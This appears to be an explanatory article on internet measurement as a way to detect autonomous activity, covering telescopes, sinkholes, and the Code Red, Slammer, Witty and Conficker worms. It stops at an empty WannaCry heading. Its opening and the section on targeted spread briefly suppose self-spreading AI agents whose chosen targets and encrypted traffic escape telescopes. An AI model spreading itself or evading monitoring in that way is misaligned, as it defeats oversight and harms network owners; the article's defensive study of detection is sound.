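# Internet Measurement and Network Telemetry as Detectors of Autonomous Activity, from Worms and Botnets to AI Agents

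## How the internet is observed from outside

Internet measurement is the practice of collecting and studying data about how the internet works, including which networks can reach which others, how much traffic passes between them, and which machines respond when contacted. It relies on telemetry, the records that networks and machines produce about their own activity. Engineers use it mostly to find faults. Since about 2001, security researchers have also used it to track worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help), then botnets (groups of compromised machines under a common controller), and then internet shutdowns ordered by governments. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps, began to appear in these records too.

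The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, and no complete log of it exists. Outsiders can observe it only from vantage points, places in the network where someone takes measurements, and the choice of place determines what they can detect. The chance that outsiders would notice a self-spreading AI agent or a covert AI-assisted attack depends first on where the instruments are and who may read their data.

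### One connection and the records it leaves

When someone opens a web page, their laptop and the web server exchange packets, small pieces of data that each carry the addresses of the sender and the destination. IPv4, the older address system and still the one that most measurement relies on, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. IPv6, its successor, has too many for anyone to try them all.

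To reach a name such as example.org, the laptop first needs its address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider or a large technology company. The resolver looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory. The resolver's operator can then log who asked, for which name, when, and what answer came back. Any network that carries the query unencrypted can do the same. Columbia University's *Data Description*, which documents a network traffic dataset for researchers, lists the name, the query type and how long the answer stays valid among the dataset's fields. Passive DNS is a stored history of such answers, usually without the identity of the person who asked. An investigator with one malicious name can use it to find the addresses that name previously led to, and then other names that led to the same addresses.

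Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. An individual user leaves no trace in BGP, because it describes routes and contains nothing about the traffic. The routes are public because several projects persuade networks to send them copies. APNIC's *All the new things* (2026), a report from one such project, RouteViews at the University of Oregon, counts 883 sessions in which 277 networks share their full view of the routes. The largest of these views contain 1.1 million blocks of IPv4 addresses.

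The laptop and the server then set up an encrypted session using the TLS protocol. The laptop's opening message normally contains the website's name in readable form, since one server address often hosts many sites. The server replies with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. The current version of TLS encrypts the certificate in transit, but the authorities also record the certificates they issue in public, append-only certificate transparency logs. Anyone can therefore learn that a certificate for example.org exists, and when an authority issued it, without observing any connections.

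While the page loads, the routers on the way can write flow records, which summarize who connected to whom, when and with how much data, but leave out the content. *Effects of Encryption* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) describes the two common formats, NetFlow and its more flexible descendant IPFIX. Both identify a flow by five values: the two addresses, the two port numbers (which indicate the service on each machine) and the protocol. Each network operator keeps its own flow records and rarely shares them, partly because together they reveal private and commercially sensitive information. The web server logs the request in full. If the site sits behind a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a very large number of websites, that company usually has the full log too.

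### What encryption hides and what it leaves

Encryption hides the content of traffic, such as pages, passwords and commands, but leaves the endpoints, timing and volume visible. An encrypted transfer is practically the same length as an unencrypted one, as Moriarty and Morton point out, and its speed and rhythm, which tend to be typical of the application, hardly change either. Padding makes these patterns less distinct, as do newer protocols that send several streams through one connection.

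The website's name is becoming harder to observe. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), an internet standard since March 2026, specifies how a browser can encrypt the opening message too. An observer on the path then learns which hosting provider the laptop contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues note that unencrypted DNS queries, or a server address that only one site uses, still reveal the name. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) adds that a well-equipped eavesdropper can guess the site from the size and timing of packets, though this takes more computation and produces more errors.

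Encryption hinders security work less than it might seem to. Botnets typically encrypted their command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines, well before 2018, so Moriarty and Morton expected more encryption elsewhere to change little about how defenders find botnets. Encryption also leaves some activity visible when an AI agent works through a commercial model. A network on the path can log that a machine contacts the company running the model, how often it does so, and how much data is exchanged, but only the two ends of the connection can read the instructions and the model's answers.

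### Passive observation

Passive observers record traffic that reaches or passes them without their prompting. The purest example is the network telescope, a block of routed addresses that no machine uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so each packet is a mistake, a scan, an attack or a by-product of an attack.

CAIDA, the Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis in San Diego, runs a network telescope on addresses that belong to an amateur radio organisation. The telescope covers about one in 340 of all IPv4 addresses, minus those that radio amateurs use themselves. The larger this share, the sooner a randomly spreading worm is likely to hit it. The telescope also receives traffic from the victims of some flooding attacks. In one kind, the attacker puts a false, random sender's address on every packet, and the victim, unable to tell these requests from real ones,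 replies to the false addresses. CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* explains that some of those replies, sent to machines that do not exist, reach the telescope, and that researchers can use them to work out who is under attack and roughly how heavily. Merit Network's *ORION Network Telescope Research Data Catalog* (2026) describes a smaller telescope in Michigan with about 475,000 addresses and recordings that go back to October 2005.

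Telescopes also fail in ways that are easy to misread. Mok and claffy, in *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)*, describe 23 minutes in February 2025 when a burst of packets from the United States overwhelmed the San Diego equipment. The system lost packets from other countries, so their traffic seemed to fall at the same time. They recorded 166 similar events in 2024. Some researchers treat a sudden drop in a country's stray traffic as a sign that the country has gone offline, so an analyst without the equipment's error counts could have reported an outage that never happened.

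A sinkhole is a server that defenders put in place of a botnet's controller. PacNOG's *Cyber Civil Defense*, a presentation for network operators in the Pacific, describes how this is usually done. Defenders find the domain names that infected machines use to reach their controller, take over those names by lawful means, and point them at their own server. From then on the infected machines report to the defenders. The security company CrowdStrike ran the sinkhole operation against Sality, a botnet whose machines relay orders to one another, with the FBI and other partners. According to Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*, the nonprofit worked to identify infections with internet providers and with CERTs, the computer emergency response teams that often serve as a country's official contact for network incidents.

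Honeypots are decoy systems with no legitimate users. They are only loosely passive, because they reply to incoming traffic. Merit runs one beside its telescope. The telescope records only unanswered connection attempts, while the honeypot accepts the connection and captures the malicious software and the commands that the intruder types after getting in. The honeypot therefore collects much more information, but a careful intruder may recognise it as a decoy.

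An internet provider can detect an attack from flow records without setting up a decoy or reading any content. If the records show ten thousand home routers sending data to one address in the same minute, the provider has found a DDoS attack, an attempt to make a service unreachable by flooding it from many machines at once.

### Active probing

Active measurement means sending packets and recording the responses. Internet-wide scanners try every public IPv4 address in turn. According to Mok and claffy, the company Censys covers all of them at least once a day, and the Shadowserver Foundation reports scanning 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses daily on 148 ports each. When a flaw in a brand of office router becomes public, such a scan can show by the next day how many of those routers are still reachable from the internet, and in which networks. It reveals much less about machines behind a home router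 or firewall, which do not respond to unsolicited packets. IPv6 has too many addresses to try in turn, so a scanner has to know in advance which ones to probe.

A ping is simpler, a packet sent only to get an echo back. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, coordinates a network of probes, small devices that volunteers plug in at home to send pings and trace routes around the clock. If a server answers the probes in Germany but none of those in Kenya, the fault probably lies on the route to Kenya. In *A Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas*, Nosyk counts 13,421 connected probes in February 2026. Coverage is uneven. On the day she analysed, Germany and the United States together held 28.5 per cent of the probes, while 34 countries had only one each.

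Some projects combine both approaches. IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, looks for places that have lost their internet connection. APNIC's *IODA* (2024) describes the project's inputs: a snapshot of the world's routes every five minutes, pings to a wide range of IPv4 addresses every ten minutes, the stray traffic from each country that reaches Merit's telescope, and Google's published usage figures for its services.

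### The vantage points and their owners

Access to the data varies more than the technology does. Anyone can look at data from the RIPE probes, according to RIPE NCC's *RIPE Atlas*. Telescope operators are more careful with their recordings because these contain the addresses of infected machines. Under the terms in CAIDA's *UCSD Network Telescope Restricted Datasets Request Form*, academics and US government agencies get the data free, while companies have to buy a membership. For near-real-time data, CAIDA's *UCSD Network Telescope Datasets Request Form* announces service agreements and licences, because the public funder expects users to help cover the cost. By contrast, LightScope's *IMC 2026 Dataset* (2026) lets anyone download two months of telescope and honeypot recordings. Shadowserver sends each network's defenders free reports on problems in their own network. Shadowserver Foundation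 (2025) put the recipients at more than 9,000 organisations and 201 national CERTs.

| Vantage point | Who runs it | What it records | What it misses | Use by outsiders in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large telescope | CAIDA | Random scans, worms, replies to forged packets | Attacks on chosen targets; the sender's intent | Free for academics and US agencies; companies pay; sensitive current data stay on CAIDA's machines |
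| Telescope with honeypot | Merit Network | The same from fewer addresses, plus intruders' commands | Attacks on chosen targets elsewhere | Researchers who sign a data use agreement |
| Route collectors | RouteViews; RIPE NCC | Which network announces which addresses | All traffic | Free for everyone |
| Distributed probes | RIPE NCC | Reachability, delay and path from volunteers' homes | Places without volunteers; other people's traffic | Open to anyone |
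| Outage monitor | IODA | Large drops in a country's or network's connectivity | The cause; cuts that affect few addresses | Open website |
| Internet-wide scanner | Censys | Services that answer on public addresses | Machines behind routers and firewalls; what the services do | Some researchers have access, among them CAIDA's |
| Sinkholes and scans | Shadowserver Foundation | Infected machines that call a captured controller; exposed services | Botnets whose controllers defenders have not captured | Free reports to network owners and national CERTs |
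| Traffic of a large operator | Cloudflare | Requests to the many sites behind it | Traffic that never crosses its network | Public summaries on Cloudflare Radar; the full logs stay in the company |

Records of actual traffic, in the last row, are the richest, and companies hold most of them. Law and research ethics restrict what the other observers may collect instead.

### Noticing, identifying, attributing

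People who speak of "detecting" an attack often run together three tasks that need different evidence.

Detection in the narrow sense means noticing that something happened. IODA's software predicts each signal's value and raises an alert when the actual value falls far enough below the prediction. Results depend heavily on the vantage point. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.2 per cent of the government shutdowns in IODA's list for 2018 to 2021 produced a visible drop in telescope traffic, against 53.9 per cent for 2022 to 2024. IODA had moved between the two periods from CAIDA's telescope to Merit's, which has less than a twentieth of the addresses. Governments may also have changed how they shut networks down, and Cheek and colleagues leave the cause open. The same team found that during a shutdown in Senegal in the summer of 2023, Cloudflare Radar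 showed traffic at two providers falling almost to zero, while IODA's routing and ping signals barely changed. At one of these providers, IODA's pings were reaching only 10 or 11 small blocks of addresses, compared with about 540 at the country's largest provider.

Identification means saying what the event was. In January 2024 IODA registered a loss of connectivity in Papua New Guinea that lasted nearly a day. The signals did not show why, and damaged equipment became the likely explanation only after news reports of riots in the capital. According to APNIC, IODA alone cannot determine the cause of an outage. Sometimes the traffic does show what happened. Merit Network's *Discovering Mirai-infected IoT devices via Merit’s network telescope* (2017) describes how researchers read the leaked source code of Mirai, a botnet of cameras and home routers, and noticed that its scanner set a number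 in each packet equal to the target's address. This serves no purpose in ordinary software. The fingerprint let them pick Mirai out of the noise in old telescope recordings and date its first scan there to 1 August 2016.

Network data are weakest for attribution, which means identifying who is responsible. An address identifies at most a machine. The sender may have forged it, as the disclaimer on LightScope's recordings notes, and a genuine address often belongs to another victim, such as the owner of a hijacked camera who doesn't know what it is sending. To identify the person responsible, investigators need other evidence, such as a hosting company's customer files, a seized server, or an intelligence service's findings. If the intruder is an AI agent, they also have to establish which model it ran on and what task somebody gave it, and whoever operates the agent and the model holds that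 information.

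## Code Red, Slammer and Witty: worms seen through unused addresses, 2001–2004

A network telescope works best on a worm that picks its targets at random. Such a worm cannot avoid unused addresses, so a predictable share of its probes reaches the telescope, and an observer can use that share to estimate the worm's activity across the whole internet. Code Red, Slammer and Witty, which spread between 2001 and 2004, all picked targets this way, and researchers at CAIDA and elsewhere measured each of them.

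### The three outbreaks

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The first version appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly. Its random-number generator started from the same values on every machine, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses by midnight, when the worm stopped spreading, as it was programmed to do. At the peak, they saw 2,000 new infected addresses a minute.

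The count is imprecise, partly because the telescope lost the traffic at 16:30 UTC to a campus router filter meant to relieve congestion. The team then used sampled flow records from the same router, and a half-hour gap in those records produced a false spike of 7,700 hosts. The number of addresses is also a poor estimate of the number of machines. Between 2 and 16 August the team saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. Many providers give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Routers that put several machines behind one address cause undercounting.

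Slammer started shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database server. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 hosts and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The worm only copied itself, but the traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. The team recorded 74,856 addresses in the first half hour, but this count is a minimum because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator meant that many copies would never have probed the addresses under observation.

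Witty followed on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time. It exploited a flaw in Internet Security Systems' firewall and monitoring products that had become public one day earlier, and it gradually overwrote the disks of the machines it infected. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) estimated that it infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. Twelve hours after the start, half of them had stopped sending worm traffic.

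| | Code Red, second version | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | More than 359,000 addresses | At least 75,000 hosts | About 12,000 hosts |
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds | About 7 minutes on average, calculated from the counts at 30 seconds and 45 minutes |
| Near saturation | Still growing slowly at its built-in stop after 14 hours | 90 per cent within 10 minutes | About 45 minutes |
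| Probes per infected host | About 11 a second | About 4,000 a second early on | 357 a second on average, 970 at the peak |

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a technical report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), gives Slammer's doubling time as 8.5 seconds. Their journal article gives Code Red's as 37 minutes.

### The logistic model, and where Slammer left it

Epidemiologists had long used a simple equation for a disease that spreads through a closed population in which everybody is equally likely to infect everybody else. It suits a randomly scanning worm well:

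da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and t is time. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the very start, when almost all of them are still clean. The factor a appears because every infected machine joins the search, and the factor 1 − a because a probe that reaches an infected machine is wasted. While a is small, the worm grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/K. Later it runs out of victims. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

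a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

in which T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected.

K can be calculated from quantities that a telescope can measure. If each infected machine sends r probes a second to random addresses, and N of the 2^32 possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, then K = rN/2^32. For Slammer, 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 machines give a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the reported 8.5. The same calculation for Code Red gives about 13 minutes, a third of the reported 37. The model assumes that every vulnerable machine is switched on and reachable and that no probe is lost, but the number of active Code Red machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues inferred from this pattern that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

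Slammer departed from the curve for another reason. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, so delays limited its speed. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no answer, so an infected machine sent copies as fast as its line allowed. In the data that Moore and colleagues plotted, the number of probes follows the model closely and then abruptly levels out, because the lines were full. The model treats K as constant, but a newly infected machine had to share its network's connection with those already infected there, so it added little to the total.

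If 75,000 machines had each kept up 4,000 probes a second, together they would have sent 300 million a second. Slammer's full rate, which it reached after about three minutes, was a little over 55 million. On a logistic curve that starts from one machine and doubles every 8.5 seconds, the worm would infect 90 per cent of its victims in less than three minutes. Moore and colleagues could establish only that this happened within ten minutes, partly because their best recording, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, stopped after two minutes and 40 seconds.

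### How soon a telescope sees one machine

Suppose that a telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses and that an infected machine sends r random probes a second. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p. In T seconds the machine sends rT probes, and they all miss with probability (1 − p)^(rT). The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(rT) ≈ 1 − e^(−prT),

where the approximation holds for small p. The mean wait for the first packet is 1/(pr).

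CAIDA's telescope then covered 1/256 of the address space. A host sending 4,000 probes a second, Slammer's early speed, would hit it after 0.064 seconds on average, and the chance that the telescope would miss that host for a whole second is about one in six million. A host that sends one probe a minute takes 256 minutes on average. The chance of seeing it within the first hour is 21 per cent, and an observer who wants to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it has to wait almost 13 hours. According to *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004), an intruder who tries only ten random addresses has less than a 4 per cent chance of hitting a telescope of that size.

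The formula assumes good random numbers, which Slammer lacked, and it describes a single machine. In an outbreak the rates add up, so a thousand slow machines each sending one probe a minute would together hit the large telescope about every 15 seconds. To be noticed, those probes would have to stand out from the background traffic. In the quiet days before Code Red, between 100 and 600 hosts were already sending similar unsolicited probes to CAIDA's telescope in any two-hour period, most of them probably looking for vulnerable machines.

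### Warning without time to respond

An alarm that goes off when unsolicited traffic exceeds a threshold will react to every burst of scanning if the threshold is low, and react late if it is high. In 2003, Cliff Zou and colleagues proposed watching the trend in traffic instead of its level. Their method repeatedly estimates the growth rate K in the epidemic equation from successive telescope counts. The estimates fluctuate when the traffic is ordinary noise, but they settle at a positive value early in a worm's spread, well before the amount of traffic looks alarming.

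Staniford, Paxson and Weaver predicted very fast worms before Slammer appeared. They also argued for a national or international counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control that would deal with worms and viruses as threats to a country's security.

Slammer left little time for either proposal to work. On the logistic curve, a worm goes from infecting 1 per cent of its victims to 90 per cent in just under ten doubling times. An alarm at 1 per cent would have given defenders about six hours against Code Red and about 83 seconds against Slammer. Saturated network links made the real interval somewhat longer, but a few minutes was still too short to convene a call on a Friday night in California. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues count as a quick response. The blocking relieved the networks but saved almost no machines, because the worm had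 found nearly all the vulnerable ones long before even the earliest filters were in place.

The team concluded that only automatic defences could be fast enough. Such defences can also block legitimate traffic, but this was not apparent with Slammer because few important services needed the port it used, so a filter could drop everything sent there. Had Slammer used the port for web pages or DNS queries, a blanket filter might have done more damage than the worm, and an automatic one would do that damage on every false alarm. Moore and colleagues also pointed out that Slammer was easy to notice because it never stopped transmitting. If it had stopped after ten minutes, they thought, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the compromised machines might never have been found.

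Code Red gave people time to respond. The worm was programmed to flood the White House website with traffic from 20 July. SpaceDaily reported that the site's webmaster, alerted to the problem, foiled the attack by moving the site to another address. This worked because somebody knew what the worm would do next, which nobody could have learned from counting packets. Ordinary owners of infected machines were slower to act. CAIDA's researchers probed 10,000 of the infected addresses every day from 24 July. Everyone expected the worm to become active again on 1 August, and news coverage was heavy, but the share of repaired machines rose by only 1.5 per cent a day. It rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm had returned.

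### The argument over Witty's first ten seconds

Telescope data can also yield more than a count. Witty chose its targets with a simple generator that computed each "random" number from the one before. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, noticed that each packet contains parts of four consecutive numbers. The missing half of the first number has only 65,536 possible values, and just one of them produces the other values in the packet. A single captured packet therefore reveals the generator's state, from which the researchers could calculate what else the machine had sent.

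Comparing this with what arrived, they found that the worm had filled the 100-megabit line to CAIDA's telescope after about 800 seconds, and that nearly 30 per cent of the packets due after that were missing. They could have seen that the line was full without the reconstruction, but they needed it to measure the loss. They also found one source whose packets did not fit the worm's generator. It was evidently running a different program, and they took it for the machine from which the attacker had released Witty. Its address belonged to a European internet provider, and they passed it to law enforcement. Nobody had identified the machine that released Slammer.

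How the Witty outbreak began is still disputed. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning from one machine, and concluded that the attacker had used a list of known targets or had compromised those hosts beforehand. Kumar and colleagues traced most of these early hosts to a single US military installation and argued that the attacker had used a list. They also speculated that the attacker was an insider at Internet Security Systems, who would have known which customers ran its products.

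Errata Security (2014) offers a more innocent explanation. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspect all traffic on a link, whatever its destination. A sensor watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to catch a random probe as a computer with one address. The installation was Fort Huachuca in Arizona, which used such sensors to monitor the rest of the Army's networks.

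The evidence for this is leftover data in the worm's packets. The attacker's launching program sent packets of 647 bytes, but the worm's own packets had at least 768, so each machine the program infected directly filled the difference with whatever was in its memory. Machines infected later copied those bytes along with the worm. A hundred machines on a target list should have produced a hundred different sets of leftover bytes, but Errata Security found only two.

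Kumar and colleagues had rejected the sensor theory because many of the early machines started scanning before any worm packet had reached their own block of 65,536 addresses. But the sensors could have been infected by packets sent elsewhere if they had Fort Huachuca's addresses while watching traffic at other bases, which is how Errata Security describes the Army's arrangement. The leftover bytes are more direct evidence, but they rest on one analyst's blog post, and he grants that he lacked the data to rule out forged bytes. If he is right, the telescope's first Witty packet was already several generations old, and a pattern that looked like a planned attack on the US Army came about by chance.

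### Spread that never touches an unused address

Telescope data can be misleading even for scanning worms if they favour nearby targets. CodeRedII, which appeared on 4 August 2001, was more dangerous than Code Red because it left a back door through which anyone could control the machine. It scanned with several times as many parallel processes, but it sent only one probe in eight to a random address and aimed the rest at its own neighbourhood. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so the Code Red study found no change in overall traffic, and the two worms could not be told apart without recording packet contents.

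A worm that works from a list of real machines, or an AI agent that chooses its targets, may never send a packet to an unused address. A telescope also misses worms that spread as e-mail attachments, because e-mail goes to mail servers. Nimda, in September 2001, spread by both e-mail and scanning, and a telescope could follow only the scanning. Telescopes also miss infections that spread inside private networks. Among Code Red's victims, 390 appeared under addresses reserved for internal use, which suggested to the researchers that many more machines had been infected out of their sight. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, considered the figure of 12,000 for Witty too low because some infected machines had failed before sending much traffic, others sat behind firewalls that blocked their probes, and there were unconfirmed reports of large outbreaks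 inside companies.

NotPetya is the clearest example of an attack that telescopes almost entirely failed to detect. It was one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record, but it did not scan the internet at large for new victims. In June 2017 attackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread through the internal networks of the program's users, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows file sharing, and made the data on infected machines unrecoverable. Its victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

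### Smaller telescopes and a larger address space

IPv4 addresses have become scarce and valuable, and telescopes have had to give up many of theirs. Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens*, compared three of them in April 2025. In about ten years CAIDA's had shrunk by 34 per cent, to 10.9 million monitored addresses, and Merit's by 96 per cent. The third, SURF-NT, has 66,300 addresses. The formula gives the following mean waits for the first packet from one randomly scanning machine:

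| Telescope | Share of IPv4 addresses | Slammer speed (4,000 a second) | Near Code Red speed (10 a second) | One probe a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDA, 2004 | 1 in 256 | 0.06 seconds | 26 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| CAIDA, 2025 | 1 in 394 | 0.1 seconds | 39 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| Merit, 2025 | 1 in 9,000 | 2.3 seconds | 15 minutes | 6.3 days |
| SURF-NT, 2025 | 1 in 65,000 | 16 seconds | 1.8 hours | 45 days |

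The loss hardly matters for heavy, indiscriminate scanning, which includes Mirai's scans of 2016 and much of today's traffic. Degen and colleagues found that 37 per cent of sources reached a block of 65,536 addresses in each of the three telescopes within an hour. Small telescopes record more per address than large ones, but they are worse at detecting brief events. A one-minute flooding attack that sends 1,000 packets a second with random forged sender addresses has about a 60 per cent chance of leaving any trace in a telescope of 65,536 addresses, and is almost certain to show up in CAIDA's larger one.

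Network telescopes have shrunk, but the noise they receive has grown. Traffic into CAIDA's telescope increased a thousandfold between 2002 and 2022. Degen and colleagues based much of their analysis on seven one-hour samples, partly because processing the full week would have taken too many resources. In each of those hours, the telescope received between 3.3 and 4.4 billion packets, more than 300 for every monitored address. Such a recording may well include a machine that sends one probe a minute, but someone would need a reason to look for it.

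This method relies on worms probing addresses at random, which is impractical in IPv6. A standard IPv6 subnet, the size that a single household may get, has 2^64 addresses. At their peak of 55 million probes a second, all of Slammer's victims together would have needed more than 10,000 years to try each address once. A worm or any other scanner would need to know its targets' addresses in advance. Telescopes on unused IPv6 addresses do exist, but Degen and colleagues report that they attract a different class of scanner, which uses public data to choose which address blocks to try.

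## Conficker: sinkholes and the channels for sharing what they see, from 2008

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, scanned random addresses like its predecessors, and telescopes detected it quickly. On 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the telescope of the research institute SRI International, barely more than the usual background. By nine the next morning, the number had risen to 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. But the infected machines also formed a botnet, and each one regularly tried to contact a controller. Defenders who took the controller's place could observe these machines directly, and they kept records for years.

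### A new list of names every day

If all the machines in a botnet call one fixed domain name, defenders can cut them off by taking over that name. Conficker's author avoided this with a domain generation algorithm, a procedure that computes a fresh list of names from the date. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took the program apart and found that the first version, A, worked as follows:

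1. The infected machine gets the date from one of six large websites, such as Google or Yahoo.
2. It turns the date into a number and starts a random-number generator from it. All infected machines start from the same number that day, so they all produce the same sequence.
3. It uses the sequence to make a name of 5 to 11 letters, adds .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz, and repeats this until it has 250 names.
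4. It looks up each name. If the name leads to an address, the machine asks the web server there for a program.
5. It checks the program's digital signature against a key stored in the worm, and runs the program only if the signature is genuine.

Version A went through its list every three hours. Version B, released on 29 December 2008, went through its own list of 250 names every two hours and added three more top-level domains, including China's .cn.

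The author had to register only one of the day's names to reach the whole botnet, but anyone who had worked out the algorithm could use it to generate next week's names. Researchers did this, registered the names first and pointed them at sinkholes. The sinkholes recorded each connecting machine's address, the time, and the number of other machines it had infected, which was included in its request. The defenders could keep the botnet from its author this way, but the signature check prevented them from sending it a program to remove the worm.

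### From 250 names to 50,000

At first a security firm, Support Intelligence, registered 500 domain names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how this became a joint effort. Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. In February 2009 ICANN, Microsoft, academic researchers and the registries, which manage endings such as .com, formed what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the .cn names. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already secured every name for the next ten days.

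Version C appeared later that month. From 1 April it would choose from 50,000 names a day under 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to cooperate, and SecurityWeek pointed out that country registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN. Some would not block a name without a court order, although the list changed daily and a day's delay could leave names unblocked. Somebody also had to check whether any name on the list already had a legitimate owner, as had happened even with the shorter lists. Infected machines were due to contact a Southwest Airlines domain on 13 March and might have overwhelmed the airline's website, so the airline redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes.

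The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach the whole botnet. Under versions A and B, one name that the defenders had missed was enough to reach every machine that was online. According to Symantec, each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, once a day. A single missed name would reach 1 per cent of the machines that day. With n missed names the share is about 1 − 0.99^n, so the author would have needed 69 to reach half the botnet in a day.

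On 10 and 17 March, the defenders failed through human error to register two domain names (three, in another passage of the Rendon Group's review), and machines with version B upgraded themselves to C. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. On 1 April the group had blocked all the names, and nothing happened. A week later the author distributed a new version, which installed fake anti-virus software, through a peer-to-peer channel introduced in version C. Infected machines used this channel to pass updates directly to one another, without any domain names that the group could block.

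### Why nobody knew how many machines there were

A sinkhole counts addresses, so its totals have the same two errors as the Code Red counts. Changing addresses inflate the totals, and shared addresses deflate them. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* quotes a member of the Working Group who admitted both problems. According to a Microsoft speaker quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker concern continues*, researchers also distorted early counts on purpose to see what would happen.

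Which error is larger depends largely on how long addresses are counted. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten explain in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that a German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep its address for months. An infected computer in Germany could therefore appear under seven addresses in a week, and one in the Netherlands under only one. Over a year, the number of addresses no longer approximates the number of machines.

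Version C's peer-to-peer traffic was hard to measure with sinkholes, so some observers used other methods. eWeek's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* reports a count that the security company Kaspersky Lab made by observing the peer-to-peer network itself. CAIDA looked for the same traffic in data from its network telescope.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
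|---|---|---|---|
| Porras and colleagues | Addresses, versions A and B | Cumulative, to early 2009 | 4.7 million and 6.7 million |
| Porras and colleagues | Active machines, versions A and B | Early 2009 | Under 1 million and under 3 million |
| CAIDA | Machines with version C | 17 March 2009 | Nearly 3 million |
| Working Group, in Computerwoche | Addresses, all versions | Spring 2009 | Just under 4.6 million, of which 1.2 million had version C |
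| Kaspersky Lab, in eWeek | Addresses in the peer-to-peer network | 24 hours, spring 2009 | 200,652 |
| F-Secure, in the Rendon Group's review | Machines | At the peak | 15 million |
| Working Group, in the Rendon Group's review | Machines with A or B, inferred from about 6 million addresses | Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million |
| Asghari and colleagues | All addresses in the sinkhole logs | 2009 | 223 million |

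Porras and colleagues counted at least two addresses for every active machine, while the Working Group's upper estimate assumes about two machines per address. Both ratios may be reasonable, since Porras and colleagues accumulated their count over months.

Asghari and colleagues used the average number of addresses per hour instead of trying to estimate the total number of infected machines, because few machines change address within an hour. The hourly count misses machines that don't connect in that hour, but it misses a similar share each time, so it can still show how fast a country's infections decline. They had to leave out India, where providers commonly put many customers behind one address.

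### What the defenders thought of their own work

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group for its review, and members also commented on the draft and helped write the recommendations. All but one of the 15 considered the Working Group at least a qualified success at its main task, keeping Conficker's author from using the botnet for a major attack. They gave much of the credit to ICANN and the country registries. Microsoft later described the Working Group as the foundation for its takedowns of the botnets Waledac, Rustock and Kelihos.

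It is hard to know how much the group prevented. According to the review, Conficker's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and some members thought that a determined author would have found a gap in the registrations. The attention alone may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned a major attack.

Members judged the cleanup of infected machines much more harshly. They called it an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched", and some thought it had been impossible from the start. Contact with internet providers had depended on personal connections. Members shared information with the US government but received little in return. The volunteers were also exhausted, and most said they should have prepared for a longer effort.

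### WannaCry's kill switch

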